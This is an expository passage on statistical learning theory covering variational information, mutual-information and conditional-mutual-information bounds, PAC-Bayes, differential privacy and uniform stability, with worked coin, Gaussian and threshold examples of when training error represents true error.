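$J$ is 0.25 with 2 flips, 0.04 with 100, and 0.004 with 10,000. A fair coin is the worst case up to lower-order terms, so the learning capacity is also about $1/\sqrt{2\pi m}$. Abraham de Moivre worked out the average deviation in the 1730s, and Alabdulmohsin notes that historians regard this as the first appearance of the square-root law in statistics. No other learner has a larger $J$ on the same flips. A result by Aubinais and colleagues for discrete data implies that $J$ is largest for learners whose output determines how often each value occurred, and the fraction of heads does that.

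For a fair coin, the worst loss is 1 for the side that came up less often in the sample and 0 for the other side. Its average is the error rate of betting on the more frequent side. With a sample of 100 flips, this bet would on average have lost 46% of the sampled flips, but will lose 50% of future ones. The best membership test uses the same information. Given a head and a sample that contained 54 heads, it classifies the head as part of the sample. Over many such games, it is right 52% of the time.

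The second learner returns one example from its sample, chosen at random. Let the data be uniform over $K$ values. If we now pick a random training example $\hat z$, then with probability $1/m$ we pick the same draw that the learner returned, and $\hat z$ equals $h$. Otherwise we pick a different draw, which is independent of $h$ and uniform. So $D_h$ mixes a point mass on $h$, with weight $1/m$, and the uniform distribution, with weight $1 - 1/m$. The uniform part contributes nothing to the distance from $D$, and the point mass is at distance $1 - 1/K$ from uniform. Hence

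$$J = \frac{1}{m}\Big(1 - \frac{1}{K}\Big).$$

For the coin, where $K = 2$, this gives 0.005 at $m = 100$, an eighth of the value for the average. Alabdulmohsin attributes the difference to how much of the sample each output retains. Returning a random flip is the same as flipping a new coin with bias $h$, so we could produce the second learner's output from the first learner's, but not the other way round.

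As $K$ grows, $J$ approaches $1/m$, which is small for a learner that returns one of its training examples. If the examples were 100 distinct medical records, the best membership test would recognise the returned record with certainty, but the learner's output would give no information about the other 99. $J$ is small because it averages over all 100 records. A small $J$ is good evidence that training and test averages agree under any loss, but it does little to protect the patient whose record the learner returned.

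### Generalising is not learning

*Algorithmic Stability and Uniform Generalization* appeared in 2015 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. One reviewer, whose report is on the paper's NeurIPS review page, objected that researchers already knew from the work of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that stability is equivalent to learnability. The reviewer also asked why anyone should care about the difference between training and test error when what matters is a low test error.

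Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had proved that a problem is learnable if and only if some learner has two properties. Its training risk approaches the lowest in the class as the sample grows, for every distribution, and the change in its loss on any given point, averaged over replacing each training example in turn, tends to 0. They also proved a result much closer to Alabdulmohsin's. For a given loss, the expected gap equals the average change in the loss on an example when that example replaces another in the sample. This holds because a training example and a fresh one have the same distribution, so we can swap their roles inside an expectation. The link between stability and the expected gap was therefore already known for a single loss. The 2015 theorem added a kind of stability defined without reference to a loss, and a proof that this stability is necessary and sufficient for generalisation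 across all parametric losses together.

Alabdulmohsin replied that the two papers address different questions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ask when a good learner exists, and the learners in their theorem nearly minimise the training error. The 2015 paper examines when an arbitrary learner's training performance is representative, even if that learner doesn't minimise anything.

A learner can generalise as well as possible without learning anything. The simplest example is one that ignores its data and always returns the same hypothesis, such as a spam filter that lets every message through. Its output is independent of every training example, so $J = 0$ under every distribution and its learning capacity is 0.

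Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also describe a learner of the opposite kind, which finds nearly the best hypothesis but has the largest possible gap. The examples are numbers between 0 and 1, a hypothesis is a finite set of such numbers, and the loss is 1 if the example belongs to the set. The learner returns its whole sample as the set, unless two examples coincide, in which case it returns the empty set. If the distribution is continuous, the training loss is 1 on every example and the true risk is 0, the lowest possible. They prove that the learner's true risk also approaches the lowest possible under every other distribution. The gap does no harm here because the training loss overestimates the true risk.

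So the reviewer was right that a small gap is not a goal in itself. But it becomes valuable when the training error is low as well. The chain of inequalities that bounded the risk of an ERM under uniform convergence carries over to averages, with $J$ in place of the margin. For the ERM's output $\hat h$ and the best hypothesis $h^*$ in its class, it gives

$$\mathbb{E}[L_D(\hat h)] \;\le\; L_D(h^*) + J.$$

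The margin counted twice there, but $J$ counts only once, because $h^*$ does not depend on the sample and so its average training loss equals its true risk. On average, the true risk of an ERM therefore exceeds the best in its class by at most $J$, so an ERM with a small $J$ learns. This argument assumes nothing about the size of the class.

Another reviewer questioned the requirement that generalisation hold for all losses, writing that someone who analyses least squares regression does not usually care whether the method also works for classification. Alabdulmohsin answered that nobody has to plan for uniform generalisation, since it comes with stability. He added that it is useful when one hypothesis serves several purposes, such as when someone estimates a probability density and then uses it for classification, regression and clustering.

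That answer is reasonable, but an analyst who cares about only one loss may get a looser bound because $J$ also covers the others. For example, let $h$ be the average of $m = 100$ fair coin flips, and let the loss be the squared difference between $h$ and the outcome of a flip. The expected gap is $1/(2m) = 0.005$, but any bound obtained through $J$ is at least 0.04.

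## How can a bound depend on the learner rather than its class?

We can seldom compute the variational information $J$, because it depends on the unknown distribution $D$ and on what the learner would output for every possible sample. An upper bound on $J$ may require only the number of outputs the learner produces with non-negligible probability, the amount of noise it adds, or a limit on how much one example can change its output.

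### From J to the size of the class

Information theory measures the dependence between the hypothesis and the data on a different scale from $J$, and on that scale the contributions of independent examples add up. The relative entropy of a distribution $P$ with respect to $Q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The relative entropy of $P$ with respect to $Q$ is 0 if the two distributions are identical and infinite if $P$ can produce something that $Q$ never produces. The mutual information $I(x;y)$ is the relative entropy of the joint distribution of $x$ and $y$ with respect to the product of their separate distributions. It is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. $J$ also compares a joint distribution with the product of the separate distributions, in this case for $\hat z$ (a random training example) and $h$, but it uses total variation instead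 of relative entropy.

Pinsker's inequality connects the two scales: $\|P-Q\| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)/2}$. To prove it, let $B$ be the event on which $P$ exceeds $Q$ by the most, and write $p = P(B)$ and $q = Q(B)$, so that $\|P-Q\| = p-q$. Merging all outcomes into "$B$" and "not $B$" cannot increase the relative entropy, so $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ is at least

$$k(q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

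The derivative of $k(q) - 2(p-q)^2$ with respect to $q$ is $(q-p)\big(\tfrac{1}{q(1-q)} - 4\big)$. Since $q(1-q)$ is at most $1/4$, this has the same sign as $q-p$. The difference is therefore smallest at $q=p$, where it is 0, so $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) \ge 2(p-q)^2$. Applying this inequality to $\hat z$ and $h$ gives $J \le \sqrt{I(\hat z;h)/2}$.

The next step relates one example to the whole sample, and it needs the examples to be independent. Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, give a short proof. The chain rule of information theory splits the information in the sample into one term per example:

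$$I(S;h) = \sum_{i=1}^m I(z_i;\,h \mid z_1,\dots,z_{i-1}).$$

Each term is the information $h$ adds about $z_i$ once the earlier examples are known. The examples are independent, so the earlier ones alone give no information about $z_i$, and the term equals the information that $h$ and the earlier examples together give about $z_i$. This is at least the information $h$ gives alone, so $\sum_i I(z_i;h) \le I(S;h)$. Because relative entropy is convex, the information between a randomly chosen example $\hat z$ and $h$ is at most the average of the $I(z_i;h)$, which gives $I(\hat z;h) \le I(S;h)/m$.

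Dividing by $m$ requires the examples to be independent. If all $m$ examples were copies of one fair coin flip and the learner returned that flip, $h$ would share $\ln 2$ nats with each example and the same amount with the whole sample.

Finally, suppose the learner has countably many possible outputs. The entropy of its output, $\mathrm{Ent}(h) = \sum_h P(h)\ln(1/P(h))$, is an upper limit on what $h$ can share with anything, and it is at most $\ln|H|$, the value it takes when all hypotheses are equally likely. Together these steps give

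$$J \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{I(\hat z;h)}{2}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{I(S;h)}{2m}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Ent}(h)}{2m}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|}{2m}}.$$

In the 2020 paper, Alabdulmohsin derives the classical result for finite classes this way, without summing failure probabilities over the hypotheses as the union bound does. The last expression is the union bound's margin without the term for the failure probability $\delta$, but here it bounds the learner's average gap under every parametric loss.

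For the class of networks with a million 32-bit parameters, the union bound gave a margin of 13.6 on 60,000 images. Suppose a learner picks from this class, but its output has an entropy of only 100 nats, the same as an even choice among about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$ networks. Then $J$ is at most $\sqrt{100/120{,}000} \approx 0.029$. The size of the class does not affect this bound, and nobody needs to know in advance which networks the learner favours.

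The output of an ordinary training run probably has much higher entropy than that. If any change to the training images alters the last digits of some weights, then almost every sample leads to a different network, and the output has about as much entropy as the sample. That entropy grows in proportion to $m$, so the bound does not shrink as data accumulate. Entropy also includes randomness that has nothing to do with the data. A learner that ignores its sample and returns random weights has the maximal entropy of 22.2 million nats, although its mutual information with the sample is 0. If a learner takes all its randomness from a seed, we can exclude this randomness by fixing the seed, bounding $J$ by the entropy that remains, and averaging the bounds over seeds.

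Alabdulmohsin states the entropy bound for the learning capacity, which is the largest $J$ over all distributions. But the entropy of the output also depends on the distribution. If the data always consist of the same example, a deterministic learner's output has entropy 0, but the same learner may have a large $J$ on other data. A bound that holds for every distribution needs either the largest entropy over all distributions or $\ln|H|$. So the figure of 0.029 applies only to distributions under which the output has at most 100 nats of entropy.

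### One example against the whole sample

For a continuous output the entropy bound says nothing, and the bound through $I(S;h)$ often fails as well. Let the data be $m$ draws from a standard Gaussian distribution, and let the learner return their average. The sample fixes infinitely many digits of that average, so $I(S;h)$ is infinite. But $h$ and a single example have a correlation of only $1/\sqrt m$, and two Gaussian quantities with correlation $\rho$ share $-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$ nats. Therefore

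$$I(\hat z;h) = \frac12\ln\frac{m}{m-1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad J \le \frac12\sqrt{\ln\frac{m}{m-1}} \approx \frac{1}{2\sqrt m}.$$

With 100 examples the bound is 0.050. The true value is close to $1/(\pi\sqrt m)$, about 0.032, so Pinsker's inequality loosens the bound only modestly. In $d$ dimensions the mutual information is $d$ times as large, so the bound becomes about $\tfrac12\sqrt{d/m}$.

The chain rule splits the mutual information into $m$ terms, one per example, and only the last is infinite. The first $m-1$ terms add up to $\tfrac12\ln m$, which is 2.3 nats for 100 examples. The last term is infinite because someone who knows the average and the first 99 numbers can solve for the remaining one exactly. A parametric loss depends only on the hypothesis and one example, so it can't use the other 99 in this way.

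The parity of $m \ge 2$ fair coin flips (whether the number of heads is odd or even) shows the same effect with finite numbers. It has $\ln 2$ nats of mutual information with the whole sample but none with any single flip, so $J$ is exactly 0.

Bu and colleagues proved their bound for a single loss, which can be unbounded as long as its value on an independent pair of hypothesis and example is rarely far from its mean. If the learner averages $m$ Gaussian examples and the loss is squared error, which has no upper limit, the true expected gap is $2/m$. For 100 examples, the gap is 0.02 and their bound is 0.14. The bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$ and the gap like $1/m$, so the ratio of the bound to the gap grows with $m$. When the loss lies in $[0,1]$ and the learner ignores the order of the examples, their bound reduces to $\sqrt{I(\hat z;h)/2}$, which covers all parametric losses together.

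In practice, one can estimate $I(\hat z;h)$ by training repeatedly on fresh samples, because the number of dimensions involved does not grow with $m$. Bu and colleagues did this for logistic regression with two input features, using 5,000 samples. As the sample size grew, the estimated bound fell in much the same way as the gap. Repeated training needs far more data than a single run, so the method is useful for studying learners on simulated data but not for certifying a particular model.

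### Processing the output and adding noise

$J$ cannot increase if we change the hypothesis after training without looking at the sample again, for example by pruning a decision tree with a fixed rule or setting small coefficients to zero. Any parametric loss of the processed hypothesis $h'$ is also a parametric loss of the original $h$, since we can compute $h'$ from $h$ first. The worst gap over losses of $h'$ is therefore at most the worst gap over losses of $h$. This is the data processing inequality for $J$, which Alabdulmohsin proved in 2015 and proved again in 2016 from a chain rule for variational information.

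The inequality does not guarantee an improvement. In Alabdulmohsin's example, a learner returns the more frequent side of a coin instead of the fraction of heads. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the majority of 100 flips is practically always heads, so $J$ falls from about 0.024 to practically 0. If the coin is fair, $J$ is 0.04 for both learners, because the worst loss for the fraction of heads already uses only the majority. The fair coin is the worst case up to lower-order terms, so the learning capacity hardly changes. Alabdulmohsin also warns that a smaller gap need not mean a smaller true risk, since processing may raise the training error.

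Adding noise to the examples before training works in the same way, because the clean example can influence the hypothesis only through its noisy version. Suppose a learner averages 100 flips of a fair coin. If each flip is first replaced, with probability $1/2$, by a new fair flip, $J$ drops from 0.04 to 0.02. The noise also reduces accuracy, because it moves the average for a biased coin towards $1/2$, and correcting for this amplifies the error.

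Adding noise to the output can reduce an infinite mutual information to a small one. For the learner that averages $m$ standard Gaussians, $I(S;h)$ is infinite. If the learner adds independent Gaussian noise with variance $1/m$, equal to the variance of the average, $I(S;h)$ falls to $\tfrac12\ln 2 \approx 0.35$ nats.

Bu and colleagues analyse a training method that adds noise at every step. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics moves the weights a small distance against the gradient of the loss on one example, then adds Gaussian noise to each weight. Only the steps that use a given example can reveal anything new about it. If the gradient has length at most $L$, the step size is $\eta$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, each such step reveals at most $\eta^2L^2/(2\sigma^2)$ nats. After $K$ passes through the data with constant settings, we get

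$$J \le \frac{\eta L}{2\sigma}\sqrt K.$$

For ten passes with noise 100 times as large as the longest possible step, the bound is about 0.016. It covers all parametric losses, although the learner uses the gradient of only one. But it doesn't shrink with $m$ unless the steps become smaller relative to the noise. Bu and colleagues obtain a bound of order $\sqrt{\ln K/m}$ with step sizes proportional to $1/t$ at step $t$. They note that with the much weaker noise common in practice, the bound does not decay with $m$.

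Ordinary stochastic gradient descent adds no such noise, so theorists often add it only in the proof. They bound the mutual information for a perturbed copy of the weights, and separately bound how much the perturbation changes the risk. Earlier analyses commonly fixed the shape of the noise in advance. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) extends the approach to noise whose shape depends on training so far.

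### Small domains

Data processing also bounds $J$ for every learner at once. Whatever a learner returns, it computes it from the sample, so its $J$ is at most that of the learner that returns the whole sample. The latter is the expected total variation distance between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities. If the data take $K$ different values, this gives

$$J \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{K-1}{2\pi m}}$$

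up to lower-order terms, which agrees with the coin's $1/\sqrt{2\pi m}$ for $K=2$. With 1,000 possible values and 60,000 examples, no learner has a $J$ much above 0.05, for any parametric loss and any distribution on those values.

In the 2020 paper, Alabdulmohsin replaces $K$ by an effective size, $1 + \big(\sum_z\sqrt{D(z)(1-D(z))}\big)^2$, which equals $K$ if all the values are equally likely and is smaller otherwise. The result supports reducing the dimension of the data before learning. The bound is not useful for raw images, where even a grid of 28 by 28 black-or-white pixels has $2^{784}$ possible values.

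### Differential privacy

The average over the training examples inside $J$ allows a learner to publish one medical record in full. Differential privacy rules this out by limiting the influence of each example on each sample. A random learner is $(\alpha,\tau)$-differentially private if, for every set $B$ of hypotheses and any two samples $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example,

$$\Pr(h\in B \mid S) \;\le\; e^{\alpha}\,\Pr(h\in B\mid S') + \tau.$$

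To bound $J$, fix one position in the sample and compare the output distribution when that position holds $z$ with the overall output distribution. Averaging the definition over everything else shows that the same inequality holds between these two, in both directions. Let $t$ be their total variation distance, and let $B$ be the event that attains it, so that $t = \Pr(B\mid z) - \Pr(B)$. The definition gives $t \le (e^\alpha-1)\Pr(B)+\tau$. Applied to the complement $B^c$, it gives $t \le (e^\alpha-1)\Pr(B^c\mid z)+\tau$. The two probabilities on the right add up to $1-t$, which is at most 1. So adding the inequalities and averaging over $z$ and over positions yields

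$$J \;\le\; \frac{e^\alpha-1}{2}+\tau.$$

Alabdulmohsin's version has $\tau/2$ in place of $\tau$, which is too small. The learner that returns a random training example is private with $\alpha=0$ and $\tau=1/m$. On $K$ equally likely values it has $J = \tfrac1m(1-\tfrac1K)$, which exceeds $\tau/2 = 1/(2m)$ when $K > 2$.

The bound covers all parametric losses because the definition does not involve a loss. For $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\tau=0$ it is 0.053. Bounding $J$ through mutual information gives nearly the same value, 0.05. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* restates the bound $I(S;h) \le \alpha^2m/2$ for $\tau=0$, which implies $J\le\alpha/2$. Neither bound on $J$ improves with more data unless $\alpha$ also shrinks.

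A bound based on a worst-case condition can be very loose. The learner that replaces half of its coin flips at random before averaging them is private with $\alpha=\ln 3$, which gives a bound of 1, but its $J$ on 100 fair flips was only 0.02. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) derives bounds for private learners on discrete data that vanish as $m$ grows, even if $\alpha$ stays constant.

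### Conditional mutual information

Plain mutual information can be infinite because a single real number can carry unlimited information. Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou avoided this problem in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* by measuring how well the output lets us recognise the training data rather than reconstruct them. They draw $m$ pairs of examples and flip a fair coin for each pair to decide which member goes into the training sample. The other member is a ghost example that the learner never receives. The conditional mutual information (CMI) is the information that the output $h$ carries about the $m$ coin flips, given all $2m$ examples.

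Each example now counts for at most one bit, so CMI is at most $m\ln 2$. It is also at most the entropy of the output. The bound on the expected gap is

$$|g_\ell| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{CMI}}{m}},$$

and since CMI does not depend on the loss, the right-hand side bounds $J$ as well. The constant is larger than in the bound through $I(S;h)$ because the proof works with the difference between two losses in a pair, which ranges over $[-1,1]$ instead of $[0,1]$. This costs a factor of 2. On the other hand, CMI never exceeds $I(S;h)$, as the identity $I(S;h) = I(h;\tilde Z)+\mathrm{CMI}$ shows, where $\tilde Z$ stands for the $2m$ examples.

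CMI does not always give a useful bound. Suppose a learner returns the average of $m$ Gaussian examples, one chosen by a coin flip from each of $m$ pairs. Almost surely, no two ways of choosing the examples give the same average, so the average and the pairs together determine all the coins. The CMI is therefore $m\ln 2$ and the bound is 1.18, although $J$ is about $1/(\pi\sqrt m)$. *Individually Conditional Individual Mutual Information Bound on Generalization Error* (2020) attributes this failure to conditioning on all the pairs, which reveals too much. It conditions on one pair at a time instead, which restores the advantage of looking at a single example.

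### PAC-Bayes: a price for each hypothesis

The Occam's razor bound assigns each hypothesis $h$ a weight $\pi(h)$ before the data are seen, and the bound for $h$ includes the term $\ln(1/\pi(h))$. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, extend this to learners that return a probability distribution over hypotheses and draw from it to make predictions. The weights form a distribution $\pi$ called the prior, which is fixed before the sample is seen. The learner chooses a distribution $Q$, called the posterior, after seeing the sample, and the bound includes $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\pi)$ in place of $\ln(1/\pi(h))$.

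Fix a loss with values in $[0,1]$ and a number $\lambda>0$, and define $f(h) = \lambda m\,(L_D(h)-L_S(h)) - \lambda^2m/8$. For a fixed $h$, Hoeffding's lemma implies that $\mathbb E_S[e^{f(h)}]\le 1$, and this remains true after averaging over $h$ drawn from $\pi$. By Markov's inequality, the average $\mathbb E_{h\sim\pi}[e^{f(h)}]$ is therefore at most $1/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Moving from the prior to the posterior uses a general fact about relative entropy: for every $Q$,

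$$\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}[f(h)] \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(Q\|\pi) + \ln \mathbb E_{h\sim\pi}[e^{f(h)}].$$

(The difference between the two sides is itself a relative entropy, of $Q$ with respect to $\pi$ reweighted by $e^f$, so it can't be negative.) Hence, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all posteriors $Q$ satisfy

$$\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\big[L_D(h)-L_S(h)\big] \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda m}+\frac{\lambda}{8}.$$

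The best $\lambda$ would make the right-hand side $\sqrt{(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\pi)+\ln(1/\delta))/(2m)}$, which is the Occam's razor bound if $Q$ puts all its weight on one hypothesis. But the best $\lambda$ depends on $Q$, and so on the sample, while the proof needs $\lambda$ fixed in advance. Choosing $\lambda$ from a preset grid solves this, but adds a small logarithmic term to the bound. *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (Banerjee and Montúfar, 2021) points out errors in two earlier papers that optimised $\lambda$ without accounting for its dependence on the sample.

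The complexity term in a PAC-Bayes bound is smaller for a spread-out posterior than for a single hypothesis. Suppose the prior is uniform over the million-parameter class and a trained network still works when we randomise the last 20 of the 32 bits of every weight. The complexity term then drops from 32 to 12 bits per weight. On 60,000 images that lowers the margin from 13.6 to about 8.3, which is still vacuous, but researchers have used the same effect to compute bounds below 1 for real networks. In a continuous class with a continuous prior, the complexity term is infinite for a single hypothesis, so the bound is vacuous for a network unless we add noise to its weights.

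The samples on which the bound fails depend on the loss, so the guarantee covers one loss at a time. Covering ten losses together adds $\ln 10$ to the price. Averaged over samples, however, the same price limits the gap for all parametric losses. If $P_h$ is the distribution of the learner's output over all samples and $Q_S$ is the posterior for sample $S$, then

$$\mathbb E_S\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q_S\|\pi)\big] = I(S;h)+\mathrm{KL}(P_h\|\pi),$$

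and so $J \le \sqrt{\mathbb E_S[\mathrm{KL}(Q_S\|\pi)]/(2m)}$ for any prior. The best prior is $P_h$ itself, for which the average price is exactly $I(S;h)$. *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_\alpha$* (2026) describes the two approaches as complementary for this reason. Nobody can compute $P_h$ without knowing $D$, whereas a PAC-Bayes user can write down a prior and evaluate the price on the one sample available, with a guarantee in probability.

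### Uniform stability

The last route compares losses directly and uses no information theory. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, define a learner as uniformly stable if leaving out one training example barely changes its loss on any point. It is more convenient here to replace the example, which at most doubles the change. Let $A(S)$ be the learner's output on $S$, and let $S^{(i)}$ be the sample with $z_i$ replaced by another example $z_i'$. The learner is $\beta$-uniformly stable for a loss $\ell$ if

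$$|\ell(A(S),z)-\ell(A(S^{(i)}),z)| \le \beta$$

for every sample, every replacement and every point $z$. If the learner is random, the definition compares its expected losses.

A stable learner's expected gap is at most $\beta$. The proof uses the same swap as the identity of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. Let $z_i'$ be a fresh draw from $D$. Exchanging the names of $z_i$ and $z_i'$ turns $S$ into $S^{(i)}$, so the expected training loss on $z_i$ equals $\mathbb E[\ell(A(S^{(i)}),z_i')]$. Averaging over the positions gives

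$$g_\ell = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb E\big[\ell(A(S),z_i')-\ell(A(S^{(i)}),z_i')\big],$$

and no term exceeds $\beta$ in size. The hypothesis class plays no part in the argument. Bousquet and Elisseeff also derive bounds in probability from the same condition.

For a single loss, the bound given by $\beta$ can be tighter than every bound based on $J$. For the average of 100 fair coin flips under squared loss, any bound based on $J$ is at least 0.04. Replacing one flip changes the average by at most 0.01 and the squared loss by at most 0.02, so $\beta$ is at most 0.02.

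The condition is nevertheless demanding, because it must hold for every sample, however unlikely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that it can be too strong for large models with non-convex losses. It works especially badly for the 0–1 loss. If a learner makes no random choices, replacing an example changes its 0–1 loss on a point by either 0 or 1, so $\beta$ is 1 unless the learner ignores its data. Bousquet and Elisseeff handle classification through real-valued scores, whose losses can change by small amounts. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) relaxes the condition by letting $\beta$ depend on the sample, and the average of $\beta$ then bounds the expected gap.

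A learner can be stable for one loss and still fail to generalise for another. Suppose a learner always predicts 0.5 plus a number smaller than one millionth, and the digits of that number store the training sample. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, replacing one training example changes the learner's squared loss by at most about one millionth, so the expected gap for that loss is practically 0. If the data come from a continuous distribution, another parametric loss can use the digits to identify every training example, so $J$ is 1.

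## Does uniform convergence imply uniform generalisation, or the reverse?

Neither guarantee implies the other. Uniform convergence under one loss does not prevent a learner from storing its training sample in its hypothesis, where another loss can reveal it. Conversely, a learner can generalise uniformly even if its hypothesis class lacks uniform convergence. The previous section described a learner that was uniformly stable for one loss but hid its sample in the digits of a prediction. An ERM can hide its sample the same way on a class of VC dimension 1, the smallest VC dimension an infinite class can have.

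### A threshold that contains its sample

Let the inputs be numbers between 0 and 1. A threshold $h$ labels $x$ positive if $x \ge h$ and negative otherwise. Thresholds can give a single point either label, but they can't label the smaller of two points positive and the larger one negative, so their VC dimension is 1. They can label $m$ points in at most $m+1$ ways. With 10,000 examples, the growth-function bound implies that, with probability at least 0.95, no threshold's true error exceeds its training error by more than about 0.10, whatever the distribution.

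Suppose the inputs are uniform and the threshold 1/2 labels all of them correctly. The thresholds with zero training error form an interval from the largest negative training input to the smallest positive one. Its average length is about $2/m$, which is 0.0002 for 10,000 examples. An ERM may return any number in that interval. Alabdulmohsin constructs one that takes the midpoint, keeps its first few digits, and replaces the rest with a code for the whole training sample. The code can list the first digit of every input, then the second digit of every input, and so on. It can leave out the labels because the threshold reproduces them.

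If the learner keeps six decimal places, the new number differs from the midpoint by less than a millionth. It therefore stays inside the interval unless the interval is shorter than two millionths, which happens for about one sample in 5,000. In that case the learner returns the midpoint instead.

This learner has zero training error on every sample, and its true error averages less than 0.0002. Suppose we score the same threshold with another loss, which is 1 if the input is among the numbers decoded from $h$ and 0 otherwise. This loss is parametric, because it depends only on $h$ and the example. Its average is 1 on the training sample and 0 on fresh data, except for the one sample in 5,000 without a code, so $J$ is at least 0.9998. Keeping more digits of the midpoint brings $J$ arbitrarily close to 1 at any sample size. Hence no useful bound on $J$ that covers every ERM can depend on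 the VC dimension and the sample size alone. If a hospital published such a threshold as the cut-off for a blood test, it would also reveal the test result of every patient in its sample.

The example doesn't contradict the theorem of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, because their theorem concerns one loss at a time. As Alabdulmohsin explains in the 2016 paper, a parametric loss $\ell(h,z)$ is a family of functions of $z$, one for each $h$, and uniform convergence holds within the family of a single loss. The VC dimension of a hypothesis class therefore depends on the loss. For the classification error, the family has VC dimension 1. For the decoding loss, the same thresholds give a family with VC dimension at least $m$, because for suitable $m$ points and any subset of them, some threshold encodes a sample that contains exactly that subset.

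An ERM that returns the midpoint avoids this problem, although its output also has infinitely many digits. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* notes that the most natural learners for thresholds have infinite mutual information with the sample whenever the data are continuous, but the midpoint's $J$ is still tiny. By the data processing inequality, it is at most the $J$ of a learner that returns both ends of the interval. Given the two ends, the other $m-2$ inputs are uniform over the rest of the range. A random training example is therefore one of the two ends with probability $2/m$, and otherwise it avoids an interval of length about $2/m$. The resulting total variation distance is about $2.5/m$, or 0.00025 for 10,000 examples. Both learners are ERMs on the same class and the same data, but one has a $J$ close to 0 and the other close to 1.

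### Finite precision

The hidden code needs unlimited digits, and computers do not have them. If the threshold is a 64-bit number, there are at most $2^{64}$ possible outputs, and the bound $\sqrt{\ln|H|/(2m)}$ from the previous section gives

$$J \le \sqrt{\frac{64\ln 2}{20{,}000}} \approx 0.047$$

for 10,000 examples. This holds for every learner that returns a 64-bit threshold and for every distribution. The bound reaches 1 only when the threshold has about 29,000 bits, or nearly 3 bits per training example.

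A learner designed to reveal its training data can bring $J$ fairly close to 0.047. It needs about 24 bits to keep the threshold inside the interval, which leaves 40 to spare. Before seeing the data, it fixes a list of $2^{40}$ random subsets of the inputs, each covering half of them. It then uses the spare bits to record which subset contains the largest share of the training sample. With so many subsets to choose from, the chosen one contains about 53.5% of the training inputs but only 50% of fresh ones, so $J$ is at least 0.035. Using the spare bits to record two training inputs roughly would contribute only about $2/m$ to $J$.

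Finite precision gives a useful guarantee only if the output has few bits compared with the size of the sample. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 32 million bits, or about 533 for each of 60,000 training images, which is far more than it takes to tell the images apart.

### Uniform generalisation without uniform convergence

For the other direction, Alabdulmohsin uses a problem with $d$ items, where a hypothesis is any set of items and the loss is 1 if the example is not in the set. It is like a shop that chooses which items to stock and loses a sale whenever a customer asks for something else, with no cost for stocking more. For any group of items, some hypothesis has loss 1 on exactly that group, so the VC dimension is $d$.

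The learner that always stocks everything has zero loss on every sample and every distribution, so it is an ERM. It ignores the data, so $J = 0$. Uniform convergence fails badly if $d$ is much larger than $m$. Suppose customers ask for a million items equally often and the sample has 10,000 requests. The set of items that appear in the sample has zero training loss, but it misses about 99% of future requests. If there are infinitely many items, uniform convergence fails at every sample size.

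The VC dimension is misleading here because it counts hypotheses that no sensible learner would choose. A shop that stocks items 1, 2 and 3 does at least as well as one that stocks only item 1, whatever customers want. Alabdulmohsin calls this domination. The full set dominates every other hypothesis, but an ERM need not choose it. A learner that stocks exactly the items in its sample also has zero training loss, and its $J$ is about 0.99.

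A learner may also ignore most of a rich class without domination. Suppose the class contains every function from inputs to labels, so that its VC dimension is infinite if there are infinitely many inputs, but the learner only picks the best of 1,000 classifiers fixed in advance. With 10,000 examples, the learner's $J$ is at most $\sqrt{\ln 1000/20{,}000} \approx 0.019$. In the 2015 paper, Alabdulmohsin gives this freedom to restrict the search as the reason uniform convergence is not necessary for generalisation.

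Uniform convergence holds for the 1,000 classifiers in this example, but it fails for the set of possible outputs if the learner adds some randomness. Suppose that, after picking the best classifier, the learner flips the prediction at a finite set of inputs chosen at random, without looking at the data again. Its possible outputs now include every way of changing one of the 1,000 classifiers at finitely many inputs, and that set has infinite VC dimension. By the data processing inequality, $J$ is still at most 0.019. If the inputs are continuous, the flips don't change the true error.

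### Breaking ties by a fixed order

The threshold could contain its sample because many thresholds had the same training error and the learner used the sample to choose among them. The learner loses this freedom if we order the hypotheses before seeing any data and it returns the first one with the lowest training error. The order is a well-ordering if every non-empty set of hypotheses has a first member. Alabdulmohsin proves that, for a 0–1 loss, the learning capacity of this ERM learner tends to 0 if the VC dimension is finite.

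The conditional mutual information (CMI) from the previous section, in which coin flips pick the sample from $m$ pairs of examples, gives a short proof. Group together the hypotheses that have the same losses on all $2m$ examples. There are at most $\Pi_H(2m)$ groups, and each has a first member. All hypotheses in a group have the same training error, whichever way the coins fall. So if one member of a group is an ERM, all of them are, and the learner's output must be the first member of its group. Once the $2m$ examples are known, the learner therefore has at most $\Pi_H(2m)$ possible outputs. CMI is at most the logarithm of that number, and the CMI bound gives

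$$J \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\ln \Pi_H(2m)}{m}}$$

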